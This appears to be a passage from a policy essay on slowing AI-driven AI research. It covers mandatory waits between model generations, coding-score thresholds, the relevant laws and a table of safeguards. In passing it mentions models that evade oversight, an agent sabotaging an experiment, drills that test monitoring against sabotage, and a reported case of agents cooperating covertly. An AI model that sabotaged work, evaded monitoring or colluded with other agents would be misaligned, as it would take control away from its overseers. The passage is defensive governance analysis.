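A developer could also limit how it uses a new model without first proving that the model is dangerous. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes requiring this by law. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the plan would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help improve its successor. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

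How much a wait slows research depends heavily on its length. Suppose a much stronger model arrives every 120 days and would triple the pace of research, while the previous model, which stays in use during the wait, doubles it. A 90-day wait lowers the average pace from 3 times normal to 2.25, a cut of a quarter. A 14-day wait gives testers some time but lowers the average only to about 2.9.

This approach handles both hard cases better than a coding threshold does. It applies to both the model with taste and the one that codes, as long as each counts as much stronger than its predecessor. Its weak point is the definition of "much stronger". If the rule compares each model only with the last one, a company could release seven models that are each 10% better, nearly double its capability and never have to wait. The rule would have to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait.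 It would also have to measure ability broadly, with coding as at most one part, so that a company couldn't avoid a wait by improving something the rule doesn't measure.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the plan a step in the right direction but far too weak. He thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far too short to allow this without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. Ten 90-day waits total about two and a half years, so on his view even the stricter version gives too little time. Someone who expects the safety problems to be easier could reasonably accept the stricter version, since 90 days is long enough for most of the tests a coding alarm might trigger.

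### What current laws cover

California's law on frontier AI covers part of this danger without setting a threshold for it. In the wording that Chan and colleagues quote, a large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk from models that get around oversight. That would cover an agent that sabotages an experiment, but the passage doesn't name automated AI research. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because one of its recitals lists models that train other models among the possible risks, though recitals explain the law and don't themselves impose duties.

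Less information is available at the US federal level. IFP wants Congress to require incident reports, whistleblower protections, and transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research. The White House has announced a framework for evaluating frontier models, but *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House is keeping the document private. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework treats automated research as a separate danger.

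Britain's AI Security Institute is working on technical standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it isn't trying to mandate requirements. The paper also notes that risks now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model, which is a good reason to check any trigger during training as well as before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is still looking for workable thresholds and sees no consensus on what oversight should look like, so a legislator who wanted a coding threshold would have no agreed number to copy.

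### What a false alarm costs, and which safeguards to start

Coding is one of the main things AI companies sell, so a false alarm that delayed a release would affect many customers, whereas few lose anything when a company blocks a model's advice on making pathogens. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools every day, and a company statement from early 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. Since every leading AI company trains its models heavily for coding, most new models would also cross the threshold, and staff might soon treat the warning as a formality.

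A company that wants to sell a coding model has good reason to publish high scores, so it can't easily pretend to regulators that the model is weak. It might still choose tests that stop just short of the threshold, or report a score from a setting that gives the model little time to think. The threshold should therefore apply to the model's score at the strongest setting the company uses for its own research.

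The more a safeguard costs, the surer a developer needs to be that a model is dangerous before using it. Suppose extra testing costs $1 million, a delayed release costs $500 million, and either would prevent the same harm. The minimum probability of danger that justifies the delay is then 500 times the minimum that justifies the testing, however large the harm is. A coding score might easily be enough evidence to justify the testing but far too little to justify the delay.

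Three of IFP's five criteria for early policies on automated research matter most here. A policy should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and have few downsides if the danger never comes. Safeguards inside the company meet these criteria much more easily than limits on customers.

| Safeguard | Cost if the alarm is false | Is a coding score enough to start it? |
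|---|---|---|
| Test taste, long projects and teams of models | Some weeks of work and tens of thousands of dollars | Yes |
| Record agents' permissions and their use of compute | Small, once the systems exist | Yes |
| Run sabotage drills on the monitoring | Engineers' time to build a realistic copy of the company's systems | Yes |
| Begin stronger security for model weights | High, but it also protects against ordinary theft | Yes, for the parts that take longest |
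| Wait before the model helps build its successor | Slower research, and perhaps lost ground to rivals | Only with evidence of research ability or a large jump in general ability |
| Delay release or halt development | Lost sales, and customers go without a useful product | No |

Security for model weights is the hardest of these safeguards to time, because it is expensive and slow to build. A developer that waits for proof that a model can automate research will start too late, while one that demands complete protection whenever a model crosses the coding threshold will spend heavily on models that pose little danger. A developer can instead start designing the new systems and ordering the hardware when a model crosses the threshold, and leave the rules that slow down daily research until it has the other test results.
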